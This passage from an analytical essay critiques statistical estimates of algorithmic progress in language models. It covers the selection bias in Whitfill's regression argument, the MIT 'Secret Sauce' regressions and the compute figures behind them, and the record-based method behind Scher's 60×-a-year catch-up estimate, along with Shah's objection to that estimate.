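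The results also depend on how much efficiency varies between models. Whitfill sets the standard deviation of ε to half the average progress since the reference date, without evidence that laboratories differ by that much, and warns against taking the exact magnitudes too seriously. The formula shows how much the results could change. Solving it for the two reported results gives dataset growth of about 2.6× a year (*s* ≈ 0.95) and a *c*/*V* of about ±0.25, as in the worked example.

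| Spread of ε | Estimate at correlation +0.5 | Estimate at correlation −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 29% a year | 65% a year |
| As simulated | 16.5% a year | 93% a year |
| Twice as large | −2% a year | 190% a year |

The middle row comes from the simulation, and the other two follow from the formula. If laboratories differed twice as much as Whitfill assumed, the same positive correlation would reduce the regression's estimate of progress to zero.

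### The factor of nine

The note also offers some evidence that the 2024 estimate is too high. In controlled experiments, where every model uses the same methods, ε is the same for all of them and selection cannot bias β. Whitfill puts the experimental value of β at about 0.37, while Ho's team estimated 0.040. An estimate of β that is nine times too small would make the estimated rate, *q*/β, nine times too large. Ho's essay repeats the figure and calls it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

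The division by nine applies to the continuous growth rate, not the annual multiplier. A rate of 0.9 a year becomes 0.1, so data efficiency would improve by 1.1× a year instead of 2.5×, and the data needed to reach a given loss would halve every seven years instead of every nine months.

Estimates of the experimental value also differ. Hoffmann's team published an equation with 0.285, which would make the factor seven. A later replication, *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), estimated 0.366. Whitfill mistakenly attributes 0.37 to both.

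A larger problem is that the argument corrects β but not *q*. According to Whitfill's own proof, selection biases both, and the errors offset each other so that the total yearly fall in loss stays correct. At the preprint's values, and with datasets growing 2.6× a year, as the simulation results imply, that total is 0.036 + 0.95 × 0.040, or about 0.074 a year. Even if all of it came from larger datasets and none from better methods, β could be no higher than 0.078. With a β of 0.37, larger datasets alone would have made the loss fall almost five times as fast as it did. Selection could therefore explain at most a twofold error in β, unless methods became worse over time.

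Most of the gap must have another cause, and the best candidate is the irreducible loss, *E*. Hoffmann's equation sets *E* at 1.69, and its exponents describe how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks. Ho's team left *E* out, so their exponents describe the whole loss, which falls much more slowly in percentage terms. For a network with 10⁹ parameters and 10¹⁰ training tokens, Hoffmann's equation gives a loss of 2.63, of which only 0.58 comes from limited data. One per cent more data lowers that part by 0.285%, but the whole loss by only 0.063%. In the equation from Ho's team, the data term is about half the loss, so one per cent more data lowers the whole loss by about 0.02%. Measured by the change in the whole loss, the experimental and observational results differ by a factor of about three instead of nine.

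Omitting *E* also biases the rate of progress much less than it biases β. It makes every percentage fall in loss look smaller, whether from data or from methods, so *q* and β shrink together and their ratio changes much less.

Ho's team had noticed the gap in exponents and gave a different explanation. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* they compare their fitted curve with Hoffmann's. The two have similar slopes between roughly 10¹⁹ and 10²² FLOP, where much of their data lies, and diverge outside that range. They considered the missing *E* as well but gave it little weight, because adding it to the equation left the exponents almost unchanged. That check is weak. The fitted value of *E* for WikiText-103 was zero, with a 95% interval of −0.006 to 0.250, so the equation with *E* was nearly the same as the one without. The result shows that the sample cannot locate the irreducible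 loss, not that leaving it out has no effect on the exponents. (The right value for WikiText need not be 1.69, since it depends on the text and the tokeniser.)

Selection, errors in the recorded dataset sizes, and the many older designs in the sample may each explain part of the threefold gap that remains. Whitfill calls the factor of nine "very much a first-pass argument" and says that the two exponents could differ for many reasons. The theorem doesn't depend on this factor, but the argument for it is too tentative to justify dividing the 2024 estimate by nine.

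### A growing share of followers

The theorem concerns differences between models of the same date. A second bias can arise when the mix of models changes from one date to the next. Whitfill's hidden term has no time trend by definition, so any rise in the average efficiency of the sampled models counts as progress. That average can rise because developers improve or because more of the sampled models come from efficient developers.

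Suppose that followers are five times as efficient as frontier developers of the same date, and that both groups improve by 3× a year. If the followers' share of the sample rises from 10% to 60% over five years, average log efficiency rises by an extra 0.1 × ln 5, or 0.16, a year. The estimated rate is then 3.5× a year, even if the regression has the correct compute slope. If the covariance is also −1, as in the worked example, the estimate becomes 8.6× instead of 6.9×.

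Either bias can occur without the other. If followers always make up 30% of the sample and use less compute than the rest, the estimated compute slope is wrong, but the mix of followers and others adds nothing to the estimated time trend. If the followers' share grows but they use as much compute as everyone else, the compute slope is right, but the time trend is too steep.

When leading companies stop publishing the size of their models, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, those models drop out of the regression and the followers remain. The decline of academic research could have a similar effect. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, note that universities produce a shrinking share of notable models, and if academic models are less efficient, average efficiency rises as they disappear. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*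 is the most extreme case. It keeps a model only if it reaches a given score with less compute than any earlier one, so every model after the first at each score is an efficient follower by construction.

A growing share of followers distorts an estimate of frontier progress. For catch-up progress, the followers belong in the sample, however many there are.

### Random assignment and instruments

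Whitfill proposes two remedies, and the more reliable is to assign compute or algorithms at random. A researcher could vary the compute used with one training recipe, which would estimate the compute slope without hidden differences in skill. Or the researcher could fix the compute and assign it at random to recipes from different years, which would measure the efficiency gain directly. In both designs *c* is zero apart from chance, but both are expensive at frontier scale.

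Ho and Whitfill propose a different experiment, which would assign compute budgets to researchers at random and measure how much they innovate. It would test whether larger budgets lead to better methods, as one of the arguments for a positive correlation assumes, but it would not measure the compute slope. Ho and Whitfill don't expect experiments to settle the matter, partly because testing an innovation at frontier scale takes as much compute as a frontier training run.

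The other remedy uses existing models and an instrumental variable, which changes how much compute a developer uses but has no other connection to the model's performance. The researcher first predicts each model's compute from the instrument and the date, then regresses performance on the predicted compute and the date. The second regression uses only the part of compute that the instrument explains, so it leaves out differences that came from the developer's own choices.

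A valid instrument must be relevant: it must shift compute noticeably among models of the same date. It must also satisfy the exclusion restriction, which requires that it affect performance only through compute and be unrelated to ε. Researchers can confirm relevance with the data, but they have to justify the exclusion restriction mostly by argument.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, applied instrumental variables to a different question, how easily AI companies can substitute compute for researchers. Their regression relates compute per employee to the ratio of wages to compute prices, and a general rise in researchers' productivity could raise both. They used local wages for skilled workers as an instrument, because these affect what a company must pay but, they argue, not how its research works. The estimates changed little, from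 2.58 to 2.77 in one specification and from −0.10 to 0.13 in the other. The F-statistic, which measures the strength of an instrument, was 125 in the first specification but 9.9 in the second, just under the conventional minimum of 10. Even a sensible instrument can be too weak in a sample this small, which had 27 observations from four companies.

Whitfill names no instrument for training compute, and the obvious candidates have flaws. The world price of chips affects all developers at once, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the date. Export controls affect some developers more than others, but they may also push those developers to find more efficient methods, which would violate the exclusion restriction. Anything that increases a laboratory's overall compute has a similar problem if extra compute for experiments leads to better algorithms, as Whitfill and colleagues assume.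 A better instrument would be an accident that affects one developer after it has settled on its methods, such as a late chip delivery that forces it to shorten a training run. A researcher would need many such accidents, with reliable compute figures for each.

Even a perfect instrumental variable would correct only the compute slope, not the time coefficient, which would still include changes in the mix of models. The researcher would therefore also have to decide which models belong in the sample and keep their proportions steady over time.

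## How the estimate changes with the models included

Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson of MIT, in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fitted the same equation to a dataset of models and to three subsets of it. Their coefficients for the full dataset imply that better methods cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 in a little over a year and a half. For the subsets, the coefficients imply factors of 2.2, 1.7 and 51. They were investigating whether leading developers have proprietary methods that others lack, so comparing the samples was not their aim, and the paper gives only the 7.5.

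The dataset covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on the multiple-choice exam MMLU-Pro. Most of the scores come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which Hugging Face ran for open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download). Hugging Face wanted to test every model with the same questions in the same order, because published scores often came without reproducible code, according to its post *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*. The leaderboard had no closed models and lacked several of the largest open ones. Mertens's team took scores for 87 more models from TIGER Lab, which created MMLU-Pro, and the developers reported some of those scores themselves.

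The equation is

logit(score) = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + residual

The score is corrected for guessing, and β is the compute slope. The three periods are October 2022 to September 2023, October 2023 to June 2024, and July 2024 to March 2025. Each period effect measures how much higher that period's models score than first-period models with the same compute. Ten major developers, such as Google, Meta and DeepSeek, each have their own effect. The other developers are grouped by whether their average compute is small, medium or large, and each group has one effect.

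A period effect δ converts to a compute factor of 10 to the power δ/β, just as *g*/*k* did in the four-model example. In the full sample δ is 0.692 for the last period and β is 0.789, which gives 10 to the power 0.877, or 7.5×. (The same method gives 11× on a mathematics benchmark.)

The midpoints of the first and last periods are 19.5 months apart, so 7.5× is roughly 3.5× a year, or a halving time of 6.7 months. This is close to the 3× a year from the 2024 regression, but the estimates don't show a steady gain. The effect for the middle period is 0.702, slightly higher than for the last. Taken literally, efficiency rose almost eightfold in the first ten months and then stopped. A steady rate would have put the middle effect at about 0.37, which is 1.8 standard errors below the estimate, so chance is a possible but weak explanation.

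### One equation, four samples

The last three compute factors in this table are new calculations from the published coefficients, as are the ranges and annual rates. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Sample | Models | Compute slope | Period effect | Compute factor | Rough 95% range | Factor a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 809 | 0.789 (0.192) | 0.692 (0.128) | 7.5× | 2.2× to 25× | 3.5× |
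| Major developers | 122 | 0.885 (0.142) | 0.307 (0.230) | 2.2× | 0.7× to 7× | 1.6× |
| Their smaller models | 61 | 1.096 (0.240) | 0.257 (0.468) | 1.7× | 0.25× to 12× | 1.4× |
| Their larger models | 61 | 0.467 (0.116) | 0.799 (0.271) | 51× | 2× to 1,300× | 11× |

All four ranges include 2.2× to 7×, so the samples don't strictly contradict one another. But a researcher with only one of the samples would report anything from 1.4× to 11× a year, depending on which one.

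The ranges are probably too narrow. They are calculated as if the errors in the two coefficients were independent, but a regression that underestimates the compute slope tends to overestimate progress over time. The standard errors also account for similarities between models from the same developer, but the usual method for this is reliable only with many developers, and the sample of smaller models has seven.

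Dropping the 687 models from other developers cuts the period effect by more than half but hardly changes the slope, so much of the progress in the full sample comes from those developers. A single effect for a group such as all small developers does not distinguish between the many organisations in it. If the organisations that arrived in 2024 were more efficient than those of 2023, the changing mix of models accounts for part of the 7.5×, even with developer effects included.

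### Cutting the sample at the median

Mertens's team split the 122 models of the major developers at their median compute. For the half with more compute, the period effect is 2.6 times as large as for all 122 and the slope is 1.9 times smaller. The exponent δ/β therefore grows almost fivefold, from 0.35 to 1.71. Changing only the period effect would raise the factor from 2.2× to 8×, and changing only the slope would raise it to 4.5×. Changing both raises it to 51×, because the two changes multiply in the exponent.

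The slope explains more of the difference from the full-sample estimate than the period effect does. The period effects are similar, at 0.69 in the full sample and 0.80 here. Putting the flatter slope into the full-sample calculation raises the estimate from 7.5× to 30×, while putting in the larger period effect raises it only to 10×.

The two changes are also linked, because compute and date rise together. In the larger half, the slope is lower by 0.42 and the period effect is higher by 0.49. These differences cancel out if the average compute of the larger models grew about 15-fold between the first and last periods. At 5× a year, the rate for the most compute-intensive models, it would have grown about 14-fold. So the two regressions may well imply the same rise in scores and differ only in how they divide it between compute and the period effect. If so, the flatter slope accounts for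 most of the 51×.

The evidence that the slope differs between the smaller and larger models is also stronger than the evidence that the rate of progress does. The slopes of the two halves are 2.4 standard errors apart, while the period effects are only one standard error apart. The paper tests whether the slope changed between periods and finds no significant difference, but this doesn't test whether the slope changes with compute.

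Choosing models by their compute does not bias the slope if the same straight line holds at every scale and efficiency is unrelated to compute. But it narrows the range of compute, which makes the estimated slope less precise. In the full sample, a model at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th. If compute follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, splitting the sample at the median leaves each half with about 60% of the original spread, so a few outliers can more easily change the slope.

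The true slope could be flatter for larger models, for example because the MMLU-Pro questions they still get wrong are unusually hard. If so, 51× might be a fair estimate for these models. But the larger half also contains the models with the least reliable compute figures, and overestimating the compute of the largest ones would flatten the line artificially.

### One outside estimate of closed models

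OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI appear only in the larger half, and all three generally keep model sizes secret. Mertens's team took their parameter and token counts from LifeArchitect, the website of the analyst Alan D. Thompson (not Neil Thompson of MIT). Thompson (2026) gives wide margins for these numbers. A listing of 2 trillion parameters means roughly 1 to 3 trillion, or up to 4 trillion on a more cautious view. He starts his token estimates by multiplying the parameter count by a typical ratio, so a twofold error in parameters becomes a fourfold error in compute unless later evidence corrects it.

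Alan Thompson's estimates can be accurate. He put Grok-3 at 3 trillion parameters in February 2025, and xAI's chief executive gave the same figure that November. A bigger concern for the regression is that he infers size partly from jumps in benchmark scores, including MMLU-Pro. If a company reaches a high score through better methods, he may conclude that its model is larger than it is. The regression then attributes to compute a gain that came from better methods.

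Total parameter counts also overstate the training compute of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Many recent models are of this kind. Their training compute is about 6 × active parameters × tokens, but LifeArchitect's *Models Table* counts all parameters. For example, it lists DeepSeek-V3, whose size is public, at 685 billion parameters. About 37 billion of these are active, and DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the active parameters give 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The MIT paper has 10^25.8, or 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is about 19 times as much and is what the total parameter count would give.

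### Does compute explain 80–90% of frontier performance?

The best-known result of *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* is that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. This result depends heavily on GPT-4.5, the highest-scoring model in the last period, which the paper compares with Llama 2 70B, the highest-scoring model in the first. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, or by 2.5 on the logit scale. The estimated contributions to this gain are 2.9 from compute, 0.7 from shared progress, 0.3 from the change of company and −1.3 from the residual. The estimated contribution of compute is therefore larger than the whole gain, and GPT-4.5 looks inefficient for an OpenAI model.

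This calculation puts GPT-4.5 at 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 5,000 times the compute of Llama 2 70B. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP gives 6.4 × 10²⁵, which is 62 times less. That estimate also infers compute from performance, using benchmark scores, so it has the same problem. When Epoch AI's researchers tested the method on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

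A better check is to estimate the training compute from the hardware. In an analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimates that the company trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format most common in training, and large runs achieve perhaps 40% of that. On these assumptions, GPT-4.5 used between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even 100,000 chips running at full speed for 165 days would have reached only 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

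With the compute slope held at 0.789, these figures change the result as follows.

| Compute of GPT-4.5 (FLOP) | Basis | Growth since Llama 2 70B | Logit gain from compute | Share of total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 × 10²⁷ | MIT paper | 5,000× | 2.9 | 115% |
| 5.7 × 10²⁶ | Hardware, high end | 720× | 2.3 | 89% |
| 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Hardware, low end | 160× | 1.7 | 68% |
| 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores | 80× | 1.5 | 59% |

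Compute remains the largest contributor in every row, but it no longer accounts for everything.

Mertens's team also repeated the analysis without the closed models that rely on LifeArchitect, which removed 16 of the 809. DeepSeek-V3 then becomes the top model, with a score of 73.2%, and compute contributes 1.5 to the gain over Llama 2 70B. The paper's table gives the total gain as 2.5, apparently carried over from the GPT-4.5 comparison, since the two scores imply 1.8. On that basis compute explains about four fifths of the gain, which seems to support the main result. But the check replaces uncertain figures with one that is wrong by a factor of 19. With DeepSeek-V3 at 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compute contributes only 0.5, or about a quarter. (A full correction would also re-estimate the slope with the right compute for every mixture-of-experts model.)

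The 80–90% figure comes from another calculation, which divides up each model's performance level rather than the change between two models. Compute's share is 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. This calculation needs a starting point for compute, and the published coefficients reproduce both percentages if compute is measured from about 10¹⁸ FLOP. Measuring from 10²² FLOP would give 52% and 81%, so the percentages reflect the chosen starting point as much as the frontier.

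The sample also leaves out ten reasoning models, which produce long chains of intermediate steps before answering. The MIT team had no data on the compute these models use while answering, and reports that including them makes frontier progress less dependent on scale. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI probably trained GPT-5, the next flagship model after the sample ends, with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet it did better on many tasks because of improved post-training. The sample's frontier ends with GPT-4.5 in early 2025 and excludes reasoning models, so it misses most of the roughly tenfold gain from reasoning techniques.

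### Many entries, few base models

The sample has many more entries than separately trained models. The MIT team found training-data sizes for 211 base models (the networks that come out of pretraining), and 770 leaderboard entries build on them. Anyone can fine-tune an open base model (train it a little further on new data) and submit the result. For instance, Hugging Face gives a role-playing version of Llama 3.1 8B its own row and date, and has a category for merges, which combine the parameters of existing models. The MIT team assigns each of these entries the token count of its base model, plus any known fine-tuning tokens.

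*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) counts entries on the same leaderboard by base model. Llama 3 8B had 167 entries up to June 2024, then 113, 156 and 197 in the next three quarters. Mistral 7B had 288 in all. Together the two base models have more than 770 entries, so the MIT sample can include only some of them.

Fine-tuned copies of the same base model add little information about the compute slope, because they all have nearly the same compute. They also share whatever made their base model efficient or inefficient. On average, 3.6 entries build on each base model. If half of the unexplained variation were common to entries with the same base, 770 entries would provide about as much information as 330 independent ones, and less if a handful of base models account for most of the entries. Clustering the standard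 errors by developer does not solve this, because many developers outside Meta fine-tune Meta's models.

The dates cause a separate problem. When someone uploads a new version of Llama 3 8B in 2025, it enters the regression as a 2025 model, although Meta had pretrained the base by early 2024. As these entries accumulate, they lower the measured efficiency of the latest period, which may be one reason the MIT regression finds no progress between the last two periods. Repeated entries can also bias the estimate upward. People prefer to fine-tune base models that are good for their size, so efficient small models get extra weight, which flattens the compute slope and raises the estimated rate of progress.

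For each benchmark, Zhang's team estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at a given pretraining compute, rather than an average score. They fitted this boundary to models from one period and checked how many models in the next period exceeded it. If methods had improved quickly, far more than 2% would have exceeded it. On MMLU-Pro, the share stayed within two percentage points of 2% in each comparison from mid-2024 to March 2025. Except in mathematics, a boundary fitted to leaderboard models also held for most of about 2,400 further models released up to March 2026.

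This agrees with the MIT regression, which shows no measured progress after mid-2024, but the test is not very sensitive. An error of two points could mean that twice as many new models exceed the boundary, 4% instead of 2%. Stability is also more likely because many of the new models are fine-tuned versions of old base models, and fine-tuning adds little on a test of knowledge such as MMLU-Pro.

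### What developer effects correct

A developer effect removes any advantage that applies equally to all of a developer's models. The regression then estimates the compute slope by comparing larger and smaller models from the same developer. A skilled developer that trains only small models no longer makes compute look less useful than it is. If an efficient developer enters late, its advantage does not count as shared progress.

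Nvidia and Microsoft are an estimated 61 or so times as efficient as the group of small developers, while DeepSeek is only 2.3 times as efficient. The MIT team counts high-quality data and teacher models as company technology, along with better algorithms, so some of the 61× advantage may come from compute that a company spent on another model.

Developer effects cannot correct for efficiency that varies within a company. Among the major developers' models, one at the 90th percentile of the residual is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th, after accounting for company and period. The paper suggests experimentation, specialisation and fine-tuning as causes. If a company saves its best recipe for its small models, or develops it only after its budget has grown, the hidden efficiency term still biases the estimate through differences between that company's models. The MIT team had too few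 models to let company effects change over time, so such changes end up in the residual.

Nvidia is an extreme case. In the full sample, its coefficient implies that it is 13 times as efficient as Meta. In the sample of larger models, Nvidia is the reference company, and Meta's coefficient of 2.028 with a slope of 0.467 implies that Nvidia is about 22,000 times less efficient than Meta. A few weak or specialised Nvidia models presumably cause this, because no company is that inefficient at training. But the full-sample regression gives Nvidia a single effect, which cannot describe both its small and its large models. The effect's small standard error (0.070) does not reflect this problem, because clustering by developer cannot measure the uncertainty of an effect specific to one developer.

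### Fifty-fold or 8,000-fold

The choice of developers matters even more when researchers look only at the model that reaches a score with the least compute. Among the major developers, the compute needed for 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold, from 10 to the power 23.1 FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to 10 to the power 21.4 for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. When the MIT team included small developers, the fall was close to 8,000-fold. If both falls spanned the whole period from January 2023 to March 2025, the rates are about 6× and 60× a year. The regression on all 809 models, including those from small developers, gives 3.5× a year.

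Even the 50-fold fall is only partly due to progress over time. The MIT team attributes about half of the efficiency gain to shared progress and half to the move from Google to Nvidia. These are compute factors of 7.5 and about 10. Their product is higher than 50 because Minitron 4B also scored slightly better, at 18.0% against 16.6%. Minitron's compute figure corresponds to only about 100 billion training tokens because it leaves out the training of a larger model. Nvidia cut down that model and then used distillation to make Minitron.

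Zhang and colleagues give a statistical reason to distrust such extremes. The best result in a group tends to improve as the group grows, even if nobody gets better at training models, because a larger group has more chances of an unusual result. They chose the top 2% instead of the single best model for this reason, and because one entry can be badly misleading. For example, a version of Llama 3.2 1B with "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 48% on a hard mathematics test, while the next-best model with the same base scored 8%.

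## Following the cheapest model at each score

The 50-fold and 8,000-fold falls both come from tracking the least training compute that any developer has needed to reach a given score. To estimate the rate of such a fall, a researcher chooses a score, lists the models that have reached it by release date, and keeps only those that used less training compute than every earlier model on the list. The rate is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithm of their compute against release date. In his essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho calls this the "lines on a graph" approach.

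The method doesn't need a compute slope, so it avoids the collinearity between compute and date that makes the regressions unstable. In the four-model example, it gives the true rate of 3.2× a year. But it measures only catch-up progress. It also drops every ordinary model, so the result depends on a few unusual ones.

### Twelve lines, from 2× to 30,000×

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used this method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025). He measured performance with the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models. At the time, the index was an equally weighted average of ten benchmarks. He took training compute from Epoch AI's database, corrected some entries by hand, and kept only models whose figures Epoch AI rates as "Confident" or "Likely". He set a threshold at every five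 points from 5 to 65 and counted each model towards every threshold it reached. Only one record-holder reached 65, so he could fit a line only at the other twelve thresholds.

| Score | Models that reached it | Record-holders | Period of the line | Fall in compute a year | Scher's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 7 | March 2023 to August 2025 | 16× | 5 |
| 10 | 67 | 3 | March 2023 to April 2024 | 70× | 5 |
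| 15 | 57 | 6 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 11× | 8 |
| 20 | 51 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 8.6× | 9 |
| 25 | 39 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210× | 9 |
| 30 | 31 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17× | 8 |
| 35 | 30 | 5 | January to September 2025 | 26× | 8 |
| 40 | 22 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 16× | 8 |
| 45 | 15 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000× | 8 |
| 50 | 10 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2.1× | 0 |
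| 55 | 6 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 11× | 0 |
| 60 | 3 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 5.7× | 0 |

Scher chose the weights by judgement, giving more to thresholds with more record-holders and less to the lowest two, where the data lack early weak models. The weighted mean of the slopes is 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or 57× a year, which he rounds to 60× in his title. The median of the twelve slopes is 1.21 orders of magnitude a year, or 16×.

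Most of the gap between 57× and 16× comes from the lines at thresholds 45 and 25. Without the line at 45, the weighted mean drops to 25× a year, and without both it drops to 17×. The figure of 30,000× a year is an extrapolation, because the line at 45 covers less than seven months, over which it falls about 330-fold.

Even the median depends on which thresholds it includes. When Scher repeated the analysis with every compute estimate in the database, however uncertain, the median rose to 70×. It rose because xAI's Grok 4, whose compute figure is uncertain, became the first model at the four highest thresholds. The line for the threshold of 50 then runs only from July to September 2025 and implies a yearly fall by a factor of 2.7 × 10¹⁶. With only the "Confident" estimates, the median was 13×. Across just the nine thresholds to which Scher gave any weight, the median is 17× in both the main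 data and the full set of estimates, and 19× with the confident ones.

The nine lines share many models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Four of them start with GPT-4, and four end on 10 September 2025. The early scores are also somewhat uncertain, because Artificial Analysis marks the scores of some older models as estimates without explaining how it made them. Scher found similar rates when he used only data from July 2024 onward, with a median of 17× and a weighted mean of 71×.

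### Two Qwen models

As a check, Scher compared two Alibaba models. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens. The usual approximation gives 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which he raised by 10% to 8.6 × 10²⁴ to allow for post-training. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months later. It has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token, and he estimated its training compute at 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP. In its reasoning mode, it outperformed the older model.

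The newer model used 11 times less compute and came out 7.5 months later, which implies a rate of about 46× a year (11 to the power 12/7.5). At 57× a year the same reduction would take 7.1 months, at 16× more than 10 months, and at 3× over two years. The estimate is sensitive to the release date, and would have been 16× a year if Alibaba had released the newer model three months later.

Scher also compared the two base models, which had not yet gone through post-training, and found their scores very close, though the benchmarks were not the same as in the first comparison. Reasoning training may therefore explain the newer model's lead, but it doesn't explain how Alibaba matched the older base model with a tenth of the compute. Reasoning training also makes the model more expensive to use. Qwen3-30B-A3B produced about 60 million tokens to complete the index, compared with 8.5 million for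 Qwen2.5-72B. At Scher's preferred prices, the runs cost about $38 and $3.40, respectively.

He chose this pair partly because both models were near the frontier of compute efficiency when they came out. That makes the comparison fairer than many others in his table, some of which start with a model that used far more compute than its score required.

### A wasteful first model

The first model to reach a high score usually comes from a company with a very large budget, which may care more about winning than about saving compute. If that model is inefficient, the next model of ordinary efficiency looks like a large algorithmic advance. xAI's Grok 3 was the first in Scher's data to reach 45, in February 2025. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored in the same range with about a tenth of the estimated compute. Scher points out that the field did not improve its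 algorithms tenfold in that week.

Ho and colleagues (2025) mention an even more extreme pair. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to 5¹², or about 240 million times, in a year. That rate is absurd because the calculation treats a difference between the two companies, either in efficiency or in how well outsiders could estimate their compute, as a month of progress.

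The effect is smaller on a longer line because it is spread over more time. For example, a line might have only two points, with the first model using ten times more compute than a typical developer would have needed. That excess would add one order of magnitude per year to the estimated rate if the points were one year apart, but half an order per year if they were two years apart. This is a reason to trust the lines that start in 2023 more than those that start in 2025.

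But the lines for scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20 all start with GPT-4, which scored 21.5 and is the first model in the data to reach those scores. Weaker models had almost certainly reached 5 with less compute. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, scored 8.3 and came out in November 2022, but it has no compute estimate.

The data leave out closed models without compute estimates, which could make the estimated fall in compute either too fast or too slow. Scher points out that OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's level earlier, plausibly with less compute. Including o1 would then remove Grok 3 as a record-holder and make the line at 45 less steep. But if companies with closed models have also trained small and very efficient ones, the later records are too high and the true fall is faster than estimated.

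### More models, lower records

Scher's early versions gave about 200× a year because Epoch AI's database had wrong compute figures for a few models, including Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B. The method is unusually vulnerable to such errors because a model whose compute is understated is likely to become a record-holder and change the line. Overstating compute usually removes the model from the fit, unless it was the first to reach the score.

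Correcting obvious mistakes does not remove this bias, because small errors have the same effect. The bias would remain even if every compute figure were exact, because the best model in a larger pool tends to be more efficient, as Zhang and colleagues warned.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* reports a 41-fold gap in efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles, which can be used to estimate the size of this effect. The gap equals 1.61 orders of magnitude. In a normal distribution, those percentiles are 2.56 standard deviations apart, so the standard deviation is about 0.63 orders of magnitude. The next table shows how much less compute the most efficient model would need than a typical one, if all the models reached the same score and methods never improved.

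| Models in the pool | Expected lead of the most efficient, in standard deviations | Compute saved against a typical model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.4× |
| 10 | 1.54 | 9.3× |
| 50 | 2.25 | 26× |
| 100 | 2.51 | 38× |

If the pool grows from 5 models to 50, the record falls 4.8-fold without any progress. Over two years, that is 2.2× a year. The effect is larger when the pool starts with a single typical model, as Scher's lines do. In his data, 51 models reached the threshold score of 20, and the line spans 28 months. Growth from 1 model to 51 would be expected to lower the record about 26-fold over that period, or 4× a year, compared with his measured 8.6×.

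The 4× is probably too high for his data. Many of the 51 models scored far above 20 and used correspondingly more compute, so they were not real attempts at the record. A normal distribution may also exaggerate how efficient the best models can be. But the calculation shows that a growing number of attempts could explain a substantial part of the fall.

Whether this counts as a bias depends on the question. If someone did train a model to a score of 20 with very little compute, the fall in compute is real catch-up progress, even if it came from more attempts and not from better methods. Progress from more attempts would also slow by itself, because going from 50 models to 100 improves the record much less than going from 5 to 50.

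Errors in the compute figures can create false records. Suppose each model's recorded compute is typically off by a factor of two in either direction, on top of real differences in efficiency. Of 50 models, the one with the lowest recorded compute would then have used, on average, about twice as much as the database shows. The first model on the line has no such bias because it qualified by its date, not by its low compute, so the error makes the line steeper.

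### Shah's objection and the leave-one-out test

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, challenged Scher's result in an online discussion of the post, arguing that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B were responsible for it. In his view, both were widely known as models whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for poor methods. Without them, he expected the method to give about the same answer as earlier studies. He also suggested reporting separate rates for catching up with Grok or Llama and with GPT, Claude or Gemini, because a single average describes neither rate.

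Scher had already tested how much the lines depended on individual models. For each threshold, he removed each record-holder in turn, recomputed the records and refitted the line. At a threshold of 25, the slope stayed between 1.7 and 2.5 orders of magnitude a year, compared with 2.3 in the full data. This is the only line that Llama 3.1-405B starts, and Llama was not the most influential model in it. At 45, removing Grok 3 lowered the slope from 4.5 to 3.5. That is still over 3,000× a year, so Grok 3 alone does not explain the strange result at that threshold.

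He then ran the whole analysis without either model. The weighted mean fell from 57× to 44×, and the median stayed at 16×. Shah accepted that his claim had been wrong, but still thought the mean had changed a lot for the removal of two models, and suspected that Grok 3 caused nearly all of the change. Changing only the slope at 45, from 4.5 to 3.5, lowers the weighted mean to 44×, which supports his suspicion.

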